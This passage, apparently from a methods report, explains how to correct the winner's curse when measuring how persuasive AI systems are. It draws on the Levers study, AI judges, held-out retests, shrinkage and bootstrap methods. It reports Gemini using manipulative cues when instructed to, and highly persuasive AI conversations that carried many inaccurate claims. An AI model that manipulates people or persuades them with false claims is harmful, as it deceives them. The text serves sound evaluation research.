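According to the abstract of the *Levers* paper, post-training and prompting methods raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51% and 27% respectively". The abstract doesn't specify which comparison produced the 51%, but the detailed results suggest it was the re-ranking of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Its effect was 5.93 points without re-ranking and 8.97 with it, a rise of 51%. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues single out the same comparison, rounding it to a rise from 6 points to 9.

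This was the largest of nine comparisons between a model with and without re-ranking.

| Model | Study | Effect without re-ranking | Effect with re-ranking | Change in points | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 | +51 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 | +28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 | −3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 | −2 |
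| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 | +1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 | +3 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 | +7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 | +12 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 | +8 |

The pooled gains are much smaller. For the two open models, re-ranking added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3, or about 32%. For the closed models, it added 0.63 points to 9.8, or about 6%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the closed models' candidate replies may have been too alike for re-ranking to help much. The larger number of candidates in the third study probably made little difference, because if predicted scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 exceeds the average by only 15% more than the best of 12 does.

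The small model may benefit more than the large one, but the data don't establish it. Its gain was 0.92 points larger, a difference that chance could produce given the published standard errors. The percentage gain is also sensitive to chance error in the starting value. If the group that talked to the ordinary small model finished half a point too low by chance, the true gain would be 2.54 points on a base of 6.43, or 40%. There is no particular sign that this happened, since the same model scored 5.24 in the first study, though that study used other issues in its first round. The percentage gain also hardly depends on how the researchers handled people who dropped out. It was 50% when they assumed that dropouts had not changed their opinions.

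The main problem is that the abstract compares a pooled figure, the 27% advantage of the facts-and-evidence prompt over the basic instruction, with a 51% result from one model. If both figures were pooled, the abstract would compare 27% for prompting with 32% for re-ranking in open models and 6% in closed ones. The 51% adds little to the paper's wider claim that post-training matters a great deal, which has other support, notably the 3.5-point difference between the two GPT-4o releases.

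A large percentage gain is also a poor guide to the ceiling. Re-ranking brought the small Llama model to about the level that GPT-4o from August 2024 had already reached without it. This matters for who can build persuasive AI, since a group with a modest budget could match a leading company's product from the previous year. The most persuasive system in the table, the March 2025 GPT-4o with re-ranking, scored 12.74 points, and its gain from re-ranking was 8%. The paper's estimate of 15.9 points for a maximally persuasive set-up comes from a separate analysis.

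### Searching with simulated participants and AI judges

An evaluator can choose conditions without human participants by using simulated participants or AI judges. A simulated participant is a language model that plays a person with given views. An AI judge is a model that scores a message or conversation. Either can assess thousands of prompts for the cost of testing a few on people.

The errors of such a proxy are systematic, unlike sampling noise, which changes with every new group of participants. An AI judge that overrates confidently stated statistics will do so every time. Running the simulation again, or with ten times as many simulated people, repeats the error with greater precision.

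Suppose that true effects average 9 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier invented test, and that a judge scores 1,000 prompts, predicting each one's effect with a fixed error whose standard deviation is 2 points. Under the formula, the winner's predicted effect averages 17.1 points and its true effect 11.9. That is still better than testing 16 prompts on 100 people each, which would yield a winner with a true effect of 10.6. But the judge's prediction is more than 5 points too high, and only a test on people would reveal this.

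This calculation is optimistic for searches that learn from the judge's scores. A program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise its score can drift towards unusual text of a kind the judge has never scored, where the judge's errors may be far larger than 2 points. The scores then rise while the effect on people stays the same or shrinks.

The re-ranking experiments directly test how well an AI judge's choices carry over to people. Unlike most judges, this one had learned from tens of thousands of real changes of opinion. Even so, its usefulness evidently depended on the model. Its choices clearly helped the two Llama models, but for the three closed models in the second study, the replies it preferred were no more persuasive than ordinary ones (pooled difference −0.08 points, standard error 0.49).

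Simulated participants can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues generated extra conversations on public policy in which a language model played the participant, with instructions on how much to know and how strongly to resist. When told to manipulate, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its messages to simulated people, compared with 30.3% to real ones. Without that instruction, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think this is likely because the simulated participants behaved differently in conversation. The two prompts still ranked in the same order by frequency of cues with simulated and real people. The researchers did not test whether the simulation could predict changes of belief.

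The AI judge that counted these cues was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by experts. It matched human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set, made up of messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Some of that disagreement may come from errors by the human raters, because the experts agreed somewhat more with the judge than with the raters, though agreement was low in both cases.

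Even a perfect count of manipulative cues would be a bad target for a search. Appeals to fear were among the most common cues, and conversations that contained them were less likely to end in a change of belief. This is a correlation, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. But an evaluator who selected prompts for their manipulation score could end up with a less persuasive model that frightens people more.

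Counting factual claims works better. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between their conditions, and 75% among models that the developers themselves had trained. A search guided by this count would have found the facts-and-evidence prompt.

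A judge that counted claims would also have made at least one bad choice. In the third study, a prompt that told the model to stress how many other people agreed produced 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 for the basic instruction. The judge would have scored that prompt much higher, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive than the basic instruction. The prompt that let the model choose its own strategy also produced about 12 claims, and it was 1.9 points more persuasive than the basic instruction. Since the two prompts had similar counts, the researchers learned which was better by testing both on people.

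## Measuring the winner again on fresh participants

The most direct way to remove the winner's curse is to test the winning condition again on people whose data weren't used to select it. A new group is equally likely to be more or less receptive than average, so the new score is correct on average, regardless of which condition won or how many competed. An evaluator can do this by splitting one sample in two, by dividing a sample into several parts and rotating which are used for selecting and which for measuring, or by running a separate experiment later.

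### Dividing one sample

In the simplest design, the evaluator uses a search sample to choose a condition and a held-out sample only to measure it. The held-out score is the chosen condition's true effect plus a sampling error. Because the choice depended only on the search sample, it is independent of that error, which averages zero. This holds without assuming a normal distribution or estimating how much the conditions differ. However, the held-out sample measures only the selected condition, so it can't show whether a better prompt scored poorly in the search by chance.

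Saving participants for a second measurement weakens the search. In the invented test of 16 prompts with 1,600 people, an evaluator who uses everyone in the search, 100 per prompt, picks a prompt with an average true effect of 10.6 points but reports 13.4. Suppose the evaluator instead searches with 50 people per prompt and then recruits 800 more to talk to the winner. The standard error in the search rises from 2 to 2.8 points, and by the formula, the winner's average true effect is 9 + 1.766 × 1.5²/√(1.5² + 2.8²) = 10.2, about 0.4 points lower than before. However, the final figure is unbiased, and the winning group's mean has a standard error of 20/√800 = 0.7 points.

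| People per prompt in the search | People who test the winner again | Average true effect of the winner | Standard error of the winner's new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.6 | no new measurement |
| 75 | 400 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 800 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| 25 | 1,200 | 9.9 | 0.6 |

An equal split is a reasonable compromise. Moving another 400 people from the search to the second test would lower the selected winner's true effect by 0.3 points and reduce the standard error by only 0.1.

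The standard error is 0.7 because the evaluator knows which prompt won before the second stage starts, so all 800 people in that stage can talk to it. If the evaluator had spread all 1,600 people evenly over the 16 prompts at the start and set half of them aside, only 50 of the held-out people would have talked to the winner, and the standard error would be 2.8.

These figures leave out the control group. With 800 controls in the second stage, the standard error of the effect is 1.0 rather than 0.7. The evaluator could in principle reuse the controls from the search, since their error doesn't affect which prompt ranks first. New controls are safer, because opinions on a political issue can shift between the two stages.

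Adding the winner's 50 search participants to the 800 fresh ones would bias the estimate upward for a negligible gain in precision. The search participants' average is 4.4 points too high in expectation, so the combined mean would be about 0.3 points too high.

### How a held-out sample stops being held out

A held-out sample works because it had no influence on what the evaluator chose to report. Evaluators most often lose that protection by looking at the held-out result and then changing the winner.

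Suppose the two leading prompts both have a true effect of 10 points. The evaluator tests the leader on 400 fresh people and reports the result if it is at least 10. Otherwise, the evaluator drops the leader, tests the runner-up on another 400 fresh people and reports that result. Ignoring error in the control group, the reported figure averages 10.4. It is too high, even though every participant was new, because the evaluator reports the first result only if it is at least 10. If the evaluator instead tests both prompts and reports only the higher score, the average is 10.6. Reporting every result from the fresh participants, including those for prompts that failed, avoids both biases.

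A held-out sample gradually becomes a search sample when it is reused for many decisions. Hu and Tang reused held-out questions in their loops of self-rewritten instructions. In each round, the loop chose the best rewrite on one half of the selection questions and adopted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. Both halves influenced the final instruction because every round used the same set of questions. With 16 questions, this rule ended 1.6 points of accuracy below the ordinary rule on average (standard error 1.2), so the extra check had no visible benefit.

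Questions that the loop had never used for selection were a much better check. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the instruction after 19 rounds on 64 such questions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used in its search, and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical size of the error (root mean square) fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That was still as large as a typical gain, so a sample this small can be too imprecise to use even though it is unbiased. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

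The same people can also end up in both samples. Crowd workers often return for further studies, as many did in the *Levers* experiments. The worst mistake would be to retest the winning prompt on the group that first received it, since the same unusually receptive people would produce the same high score. Random assignment limits the harm from other returning participants, although some will already have heard the arguments. Recruitment platforms give each account an identifier, so an evaluator can exclude everyone who took part in the search.

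Choosing a prompt on one issue can also overstate its effect on other issues, and this is harder to notice. Suppose a prompt's effect on any single issue typically differs by 1 point from its average over all issues. An evaluator who runs the 16-prompt search on one issue, with 100 people per prompt, will tend to pick a prompt that happens to suit that issue. The winner's true effect there will be about 0.7 points above its average over all issues. Retesting it on new people with the same issue will reproduce the higher figure, which is correct if the claim concerns only that issue. For a claim about political persuasion in general, the evaluator has to hold out issues as well as people.

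### Cross-fitting

Many evaluators have already spread their participants across all the conditions and can't afford to recruit more. Cross-fitting lets them use the whole sample both to choose the winning condition and to measure it, without using any participant's data to measure a condition that the same data helped choose.

For the 1,600 people in the 16-prompt test, it could work as follows:

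1. The evaluator divides the participants at random into five parts, or folds, each with 20 people per prompt.
2. The evaluator sets the first fold aside and finds the best prompt in the other four, using 80 people per prompt.
3. The evaluator measures that prompt on the 20 people in the first fold who talked to it.
4. The evaluator repeats this for each of the other folds and averages the five scores.

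Each score comes from people who had no part in the choice, so the winner's curse does not inflate the average. Because each choice uses data from 80 people per prompt, the chosen prompts have an average true effect of about 10.5 points, compared with 10.2 for the equal split. But only 100 people contribute to the final average, so its standard error is about 2 points. An evaluator who can recruit new participants learns far more about a winner by testing it on 800 of them.

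The cross-fitted figure estimates how well this way of choosing a prompt performs. The five rounds may choose different prompts, in which case the figure is not the effect of any single prompt. An evaluator who then picks one prompt using the full data has no separate unbiased measurement of its effect.

Cross-fitting fails if information from the held-out fold influences the choice of winner. This can happen if the evaluator creates the folds only after using all the data to decide which conditions to include or how to tune a predictive model. It can also happen if the evaluator tries several splits of the data and reports the one with the highest result.

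### The 15.9-point estimate

The best-known upper limit in this field comes from a cross-fitted analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with every method in the *Levers* experiments set to its best value at once would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the estimate was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

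The researchers described each conversation by its study, model, further training, prompt and use of personal information about the participant. They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the average change of opinion under each combination. A forest can use data from similar combinations to make a usable prediction for one with few participants. They divided the conversations into groups and predicted the result of each conversation with a forest fitted only to the other groups. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and reported the effect observed in them. They left out the first round, which had covered a different set of issues.

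As with re-ranking, the researchers avoided the winner's curse by reporting observed opinions instead of the model's predictions. They also didn't pick the 500 people who had changed their minds most, a selection that would have produced a large but meaningless figure.

The folds held out each conversation's outcome, but the issues, models and period were not new. The same 697 statements appeared throughout the remaining data. The methods section doesn't specify whether the folds kept returning participants' conversations together. This probably matters little, because the forest's inputs included no information about individuals and returning participants got a newly randomised set-up in each later study. The 15.9 is therefore a credible estimate for similar British participants discussing similar issues with those models in 2025.

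The paper gives no confidence interval for this estimate. If opinions vary by 20 points around what the starting opinion predicts, as in the invented example, the mean of 500 people has a standard error of 0.9. A 95% interval would then run from about 14 to 18 points, even with no error in the control group. The figure for initial opponents is less certain because it is based on fewer people. If half of the 500 were opponents, the interval would extend at least 2.5 points to either side. The paper also describes 26.1 as 74.3% higher than 15.2, but a 74.3% increase would give 26.5.

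Other results in the paper make an effect of this size plausible. The March 2025 GPT-4o with re-ranking moved opinion by an average of 12.7 points across all eight prompts. The facts-and-evidence prompt did about 1.2 points better than the average conversation, and giving the model personal information added 0.4 points. Together these give roughly 14 points. That sum is probably too low, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the facts-and-evidence prompt helped the two most persuasive models more than it helped the older GPT-4o. The remaining gap is also within the likely sampling error.

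The system that the 15.9 describes is harder to identify. The third study had 19,812 participants, four models, two training settings and eight prompts. An even split would have put about 310 people in each combination, or fewer after accounting for controls and the use of personal information. The top 500 conversations would then have come from several combinations. The forests for different folds may also have ranked the combinations differently.

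Judging by their content, most of the 500 conversations probably combined the facts-and-evidence prompt with one of the newer models. The AI made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation in this group, compared with 5.6 on average, and 30.0% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

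The 15.9 is an average over a mixture of combinations, not the effect of a single set-up or a rule for switching between several, which is what a campaign would use. The best combination in the mixture must be at least as persuasive as the average, so the figure may slightly underestimate the best tested condition. But this analysis doesn't show which combination is best. The natural next step would be to choose in advance the combination that the forests rank highest and test it on several hundred new people. The result would describe a system that somebody could run, and with more than 500 participants it would have a smaller standard error than the 15.9.

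### Testing winners in a later experiment

A separate experiment gives the strongest protection when the evaluator preregisters it by publishing a dated plan that fixes the condition, outcome, sample size and analysis before collecting any data. A held-out sample keeps luck in the choice of condition from inflating the estimate. Preregistration also prevents the evaluator from choosing a flattering outcome or subgroup after seeing the new results.

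Hu and Tang had such a plan for their larger study, and it changed one of their conclusions. In exploratory runs with three repetitions, loops with 16 selection questions seemed to make a model worse at sorting bank messages. In the preregistered runs, only four of eight loops lost accuracy, and the average loss of 0.6 points was smaller than its standard error of 0.7. They reported that the earlier loss had not replicated.

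Researchers who study human attitudes call a test of many competing methods a tournament. *Intervention Tournaments* (Hameiri and Moore-Berg, 2022) recommends them for work on prejudice, discrimination and conflict between groups, where researchers often develop an intervention from theory or intuition and test it on its own. A tournament helps researchers choose a better intervention, but the winner's score is inflated, like any other winner's.

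Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, held a tournament for human persuaders and then measured the winners again. This is the same study of expert persuaders cited earlier under a different title. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 British crowd workers tried to change the opinions of 2,634 people in 9,475 text conversations. The persuaders with the highest estimated ability advanced from each round. The researchers invited roughly the top 10% to the first main experiment, and 87 took part.

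The tournament scores would have been a terrible guide to the winners' ability, because each winner had only about 13 conversations. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 13 conversations has a standard error of 5.5 points. If every entrant had been equally persuasive and the researchers had picked the top tenth after 13 conversations each, luck alone would have put the winners' scores almost 10 points above the true average. Ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points in the main experiment, so winners who were no more persuasive than them would have appeared to move it by more than 14 points, more than the AI did.

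In the main experiment, the winners moved opinion by 7.2 points (interval 5.8 to 8.7) over 993 new conversations. The AI beat them by 5.6 points.

| Persuaders | How the researchers found them | Conversations | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | Representative sample | 1,108 | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | Results of the tournament | 993 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Record in international competitions | 1,030 | 8.3 |
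| Debaters after coaching | 43 of the 56 debaters, who returned | 1,081 | 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Recruited from a fundraising firm | 975 | 6.9 |

The winners' 2.5-point lead over ordinary crowd workers is free of the winner's curse, but it can't be attributed to talent alone. The winners had three hours of practice from the tournament, four days' notice, twice the hourly pay, a bonus for each conversation and a chance at a £1,000 prize. The ordinary workers had only a £10 bonus for the top tenth. To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers would have needed a group of randomly chosen workers with the same practice and incentives as the winners.

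Selecting the debaters on their past competition results also avoided inflating the result. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. Luck may have helped some of them in those competitions, but that luck can't have affected how receptive their conversation partners were in this experiment.

The researchers chose the AI's prompt before the experiment began. In the three studies of opinion change, every model used the facts-and-evidence approach that had ranked first in the *Levers* experiments. The researchers had finished collecting the data that identified this prompt by May 2025, and the new studies ran from October 2025 to May 2026. The main comparisons also averaged over several models instead of using only the best one. The AI's advantage over humans therefore doesn't come from picking the best prompt or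 model in the new data.

For the fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues selected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it had consistently performed best in the earlier studies, and they took the prompt from another experiment on political action. The model and 18 professional canvassers then asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person (interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). Luck in the model's earlier scores could have led to a poor choice of model, but it couldn't have inflated the donations. The donation result can't correct the model's earlier score for changing opinions, because it measures giving rather than opinion change.

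### Why a winner's effect changes on retest

When the winner scores lower in the held-out half of a random split, the drop comes from either the winner's curse or ordinary sampling error, because both halves were drawn from the same population and tested on the same issues in the same weeks. A later experiment may also differ in its participants, issues, models, control group or date, any of which can raise or lower the result.

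An evaluator can separate some of these causes by also retesting a reference condition chosen in advance, regardless of its score. Suppose the winner of the 16-prompt search scored 13.4 points and scores 9.1 in a new population, while a basic prompt falls from 9.0 to 7.5. The basic prompt wasn't selected for its score, so its fall of 1.5 points suggests that the new population is harder to persuade. The other 2.8 points of the winner's fall would be the winner's curse. This estimate is very noisy, with a standard error of nearly 3 points for 100 people per prompt in the search and 800 in the retest. It also assumes that the change of population lowers both prompts' scores by the same number of points.

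The formula for the expected overstatement provides a second check. In the *Levers* experiments, the debate-based prompt's lead over the basic instruction roughly halved after the opening round. Based on the published intervals, each prompt's average in a single round had a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. The true effects of the eight prompts probably had a standard deviation of 1 point or more. With these values, the formula gives an expected overstatement of at most 0.2 points, far less than the observed fall of about 1 point.

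The rest could be an unusually large sampling error, but the experiment had also changed. The first round used ten issues and 13 models, most of them open models that the researchers had trained only for general conversation. The second round used GPT-4o on hundreds of issues. A prompt that works well for small models on ten issues may not work well for GPT-4o on other issues. If that explains the difference, the first result was roughly right for its own setting, and a statistical correction would not have predicted the second.

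Effects can also rise on retest. The facts-and-evidence prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points in the *Levers* experiments and by about 13 in the expert study. The rise doesn't show that the original figure was free of selection bias. The later study used newer models, its conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes instead of an average of nine, and the debaters had chosen issues on which they expected to be persuasive. These changes could easily have offset a small fall due to selection.

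Changes in the mix of participants seem to matter less, at least within Britain. When Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the population by age, sex and education, their main results stayed substantively the same. This check doesn't cover people who would never sign up for paid surveys.

The delay before the second opinion rating can affect the result more than anything else. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from their three studies of opinion change to rate the same statements again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. Selection can't explain these drops, because both figures for each group come from the same conversations. An evaluator who chose a prompt using immediate ratings and retested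 it with ratings collected months later would see a similar drop even if the original score had been exactly right.

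## Correcting the estimate without new participants

Testing the winner on new participants isn't always possible. The money may have run out, the developer may have withdrawn the model, or a reader may have only a published table of scores. Several statistical methods use the search data alone to estimate how much of a top score is luck. Because they add no new information about the winner, they rely on assumptions that a held-out sample doesn't need. For example, some assume that the true effects follow a bell curve, and most assume that the evaluator fixed the list of conditions before seeing any results.

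### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each noisy score towards the average of its group, by more when the noise is larger. It needs only the scores and their standard errors, so a reader can apply it to somebody else's results:

1. Average the scores of all K conditions.
2. Calculate the variance of the scores and subtract e², the part due to sampling error. The remainder estimates s², the variance of the true effects. If it is negative, set it to zero.
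3. Move each score towards the average:

corrected score = average + s²/(s² + e²) × (score − average)

In the invented test of 16 prompts with 100 people each, the average is 9 points, s is 1.5, e is 2 and the top score is typically 13.4. The corrected score is 9 + 0.36 × 4.4 = 10.6 points, which matches the winner's average true effect. If the bell-curve assumption is right, the true effect has a 95% chance of being between 8.2 and 12.9 points. As in the overstatement formula, e should leave out the error in the shared control group.

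Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes because it treats the spread of true effects as a prior belief about each condition and estimates that prior from the data. With only 16 prompts, the estimate is imprecise. The variance of the scores averages 6.25 across repeated tests, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. If the variance in one test were 4, the evaluator would conclude that all the prompts were equally persuasive and correct every score to 9. If it were 8.5, a top score of 13.4 would be corrected to 11.3.

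The James–Stein estimator is a version of shrinkage that allows for this uncertainty by replacing the fraction s²/(s² + e²) with 1 − (K − 3)e²/S, where S is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from their average. For 16 scores with a variance of 6.25, S is 93.75, the fraction is 0.45 and the corrected top score is 11.0. With four or more equally noisy conditions, this estimator has a smaller total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true effects are. The error for one unusual condition can still be much larger than that of its raw score.

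This is a serious problem when one condition really is much stronger than the rest. Take the earlier set in which 15 prompts have a true effect of 8.6 points and one has 14.8. If the strong prompt scores exactly 14.8, shrinkage lowers it to 11.1, and a risk assessor would underestimate the one prompt that matters by 3.7 points. The scores alone are weak evidence of such an outlier, because a top score this far above the average would occur in about 15% of tests even if the true effects followed a bell curve. An evaluator with good reason to expect a difference can shrink each prompt's score towards the average for prompts of its kind, such as those that call for facts, but needs enough prompts of each kind to estimate that average.

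Shrinkage is more reliable for estimates than for intervals. Andrews and colleagues tested it in simulations based on the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates the economic prospects of children in each US neighbourhood. They treated the published estimates for the 50 largest commuting zones as the truth, added noise, and selected the top third of neighbourhoods in each zone. Shrinkage usually had the smallest typical error of the four methods they compared. But its 95% intervals contained the truth in less than 1% of simulations for some zones and in more than 90% for others, depending on how closely the zone's neighbourhoods followed a bell curve.

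### Simultaneous intervals

The ordinary 95% interval for the winning prompt in the 16-prompt test is 13.4 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 9.5 to 17.3. This interval would be correct for a prompt chosen in advance. If all 16 prompts were equally persuasive, it would contain the winner's true effect only 67% of the time, because it misses whenever the highest score is more than 1.96 standard errors too high.

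Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, in 95% of tests, all 16 contain the true effects of their prompts. To construct them, the evaluator replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one, chosen so that all 16 estimates fall within that many standard errors of their true effects 95% of the time. For independent errors this multiplier is 2.95, and the winner's interval runs from 7.5 to 19.3 points. Whichever prompt wins, its interval is one of the 16, so selection can't reduce the coverage below 95%. The method makes no assumption about how the true effects are distributed. However, it leaves the estimate at 13.4. These figures also ignore error in the control group. With 100 controls, the interval would extend about 8 points to either side instead of 6.

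The largest of the 16 upper limits also applies to the best tested prompt. If all 16 intervals contain their true effects, the best prompt's true effect is below its own upper limit, which can't exceed the largest one. The evaluator can therefore say that no tested prompt has a true effect above 19.3 points, even without knowing which prompt is best.

An evaluator who wants only an upper limit can use a less conservative one, the largest of the 16 ordinary upper limits, which is 17.3 points in the example. The best tested prompt is fixed, even though nobody knows which it is, so its ordinary upper limit is too low in only 2.5% of tests. The largest limit is at least as high, so it is too low no more often. It is also valid for the selected prompt, which can't be more persuasive than the best one. Selection still makes the top score and the lower end of its ordinary interval too high, and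 the largest upper limit doesn't apply to untested prompts.

Simultaneous intervals are wider than necessary when most conditions had no real chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a "zoom correction" that adapts to the amount of selection bias. It allows any dependence between conditions, including dependence from a shared control group, and can also be used to infer which tested condition is best and what its value is.

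### Conditioning on the win

Conditional inference, which Andrews and colleagues develop for this problem, accounts for which condition won and how narrowly. Suppose the winning prompt scored 13.4 points and the runner-up 12.2, a typical gap in the 16-prompt test. The winner needed a score above 12.2 to come first, so given that it won, its score follows a bell curve with everything below 12.2 cut off.

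The median-unbiased estimate is the true effect for which the median of this truncated curve equals the observed 13.4. Here it is 11.8 points. Estimates made this way are too high in half of all tests and too low in the other half, whichever prompt wins and whatever the true effects are. The 95% interval runs from the true effect that would place 13.4 at the 97.5th percentile of the truncated curve to the one that would place it at the 2.5th.

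The result depends heavily on the runner-up. In the table, the winner always scores 13.4 points with a standard error of 2.

| Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate (95% interval) | Hybrid estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 13.3 (8.7 to 17.3) | 13.3 (8.6 to 17.4) |
| 12.2 | 11.8 (0.8 to 17.1) | 11.8 (6.3 to 17.2) |
| 13.2 | −0.3 (−60 to 15.5) | 6.5 (6.2 to 15.6) |

The conditional method barely changes the ordinary estimate and interval when the winner is far ahead, which is an advantage over shrinkage, since shrinkage pulls down even a clear winner. But the conditional interval becomes extremely wide when the runner-up is close. A weak prompt can win only through extreme luck, and it then usually wins by very little, because higher scores become rapidly rarer in the tail of a bell curve. A win by 0.2 points is therefore compatible with a true effect of 9, 0 or even −50.

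In the hybrid method, the evaluator first rules out the absurd values by calculating a simultaneous interval with 99.5% coverage, which runs from 6.2 to 20.6 points in the example. The evaluator then repeats the conditional calculation with the added condition that the true effect lies inside this interval, so the estimate can't leave it, however close the runner-up is. The drawback is that a hybrid interval has 95% coverage only on average over all possible winners, instead of for each prompt that might win, as a conditional interval does. Coverage can be much lower in the rare cases when a weak prompt wins.

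Andrews and colleagues applied all these methods to an experiment in which Karlan and List sent fundraising letters to 50,083 previous donors to a political charity. A third received a standard letter, and the others received one of 36 versions that promised to match their gifts. The versions differed in the match ratio, the maximum match and the suggested donation. The best version raised $1.52 per person contacted, and the runner-up raised $1.51.

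| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Simultaneous | not corrected | $0.40 to $2.63 |
| Conditional | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

A letter can't bring in a negative amount, so Andrews and colleagues set the negative conditional estimate to zero. Even the hybrid estimate of 20 cents is hard to believe as a forecast, because people who got a matching offer gave 92 cents on average and those who got the standard letter gave 81. The conditional and hybrid methods don't use these averages, whereas shrinkage would have pulled the $1.52 towards them.

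The charity data also fit a bell curve badly, because only about 20 of the roughly 930 people who received each version gave anything. In simulations based on this experiment, the ordinary estimate was typically 61 cents too high and the hybrid estimate 18 cents too low. Their typical errors were about the same size, at 61 and 64 cents, so the correction removed most of the bias but did not make the typical estimate more accurate. Average opinion ratings from 100 people on a 0–100 scale should follow a bell curve much more closely.

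Both methods can handle other kinds of selection. A team that reports a prompt only when it significantly beats a benchmark can add that requirement to the condition. A team can also choose the winner on one measure and estimate its effect on another, such as opinion a month later, as long as it knows how the errors in the two measures are correlated.

### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates luck by repeating the selection on artificial samples drawn from the real data. Xu and colleagues use a version of it for leaderboards of AI models. The input is a table with a row for each of N tasks and a column for each model:

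1. Draw m tasks at random, with replacement, and keep every model's score on each task drawn. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
2. Find the model with the highest average on the drawn tasks.
3. Subtract that model's average on the full benchmark from its average on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the result by √(m/N), because a smaller sample contains more noise than the full benchmark.
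6. Subtract this from the top score on the real leaderboard.

Drawing fewer than N tasks for each artificial sample reduces an error in the standard bootstrap. The gaps between the observed scores are partly luck, but the standard bootstrap treats them as real. When the artificial samples are as large as the original, the observed leader therefore wins many of them because of its lucky lead. Smaller samples are noisier, so options with nearly equal scores come closer to winning equally often.

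To test the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then measured the top model's score on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark discussed earlier, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. The results were worse on small benchmarks. After the correction, the top score was still 3.2 points too high on 50 instruction-following tasks and was 1.6 points too low on 50 airline customer-service tasks.

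They also simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores.

| Method | Average error in the top score | Typical size of error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Standard bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage probably did badly because the leaderboard has 173 models of widely differing ability. The weak models inflate the estimated spread, so shrinkage hardly changes the top scores, even though the leaders are nearly tied. Weak prompts in a persuasion test have the same effect.

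The correction depends on the size of m, which theory doesn't determine. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering the exponent from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the correction for first place from 1.1 to 1.9 points. Small samples can also hide a real lead, which makes the correction too large. In an example with two models whose true scores differed by 10 points, the top score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points with an exponent of 0.9 and 0.82 with 0.6.

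The artificial samples also show how uncertain the ranking is. The two models tied for first on SWE-bench Verified ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues place 13 models in an unresolved leading group. A persuasion evaluator could likewise report how often each prompt ranks first instead of naming a single winner.

Persuasion data don't form such a table, because each participant usually talks to the AI under only one condition, so the evaluator has to draw people separately from each prompt's group. These separate groups have independent errors, which inflate the winner's score more than shared tasks would at the same standard error. When every model attempts the same tasks, an easy set raises all the scores together and hardly affects the ranking. The proofs by Xu and colleagues concern shared tasks, although three of these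 researchers had earlier applied the method to independent alternatives. If some people took part more than once, the evaluator should draw all of a person's conversations together.

In the 16-prompt test, m would be 63 people per prompt. With the observed scores in place of the true effects, the overstatement formula predicts an average correction of 2.5 points, which would leave 10.9. A standard bootstrap would subtract only 2.2 points. The actual overstatement is 2.8 points.

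### Searches that adapt to earlier results

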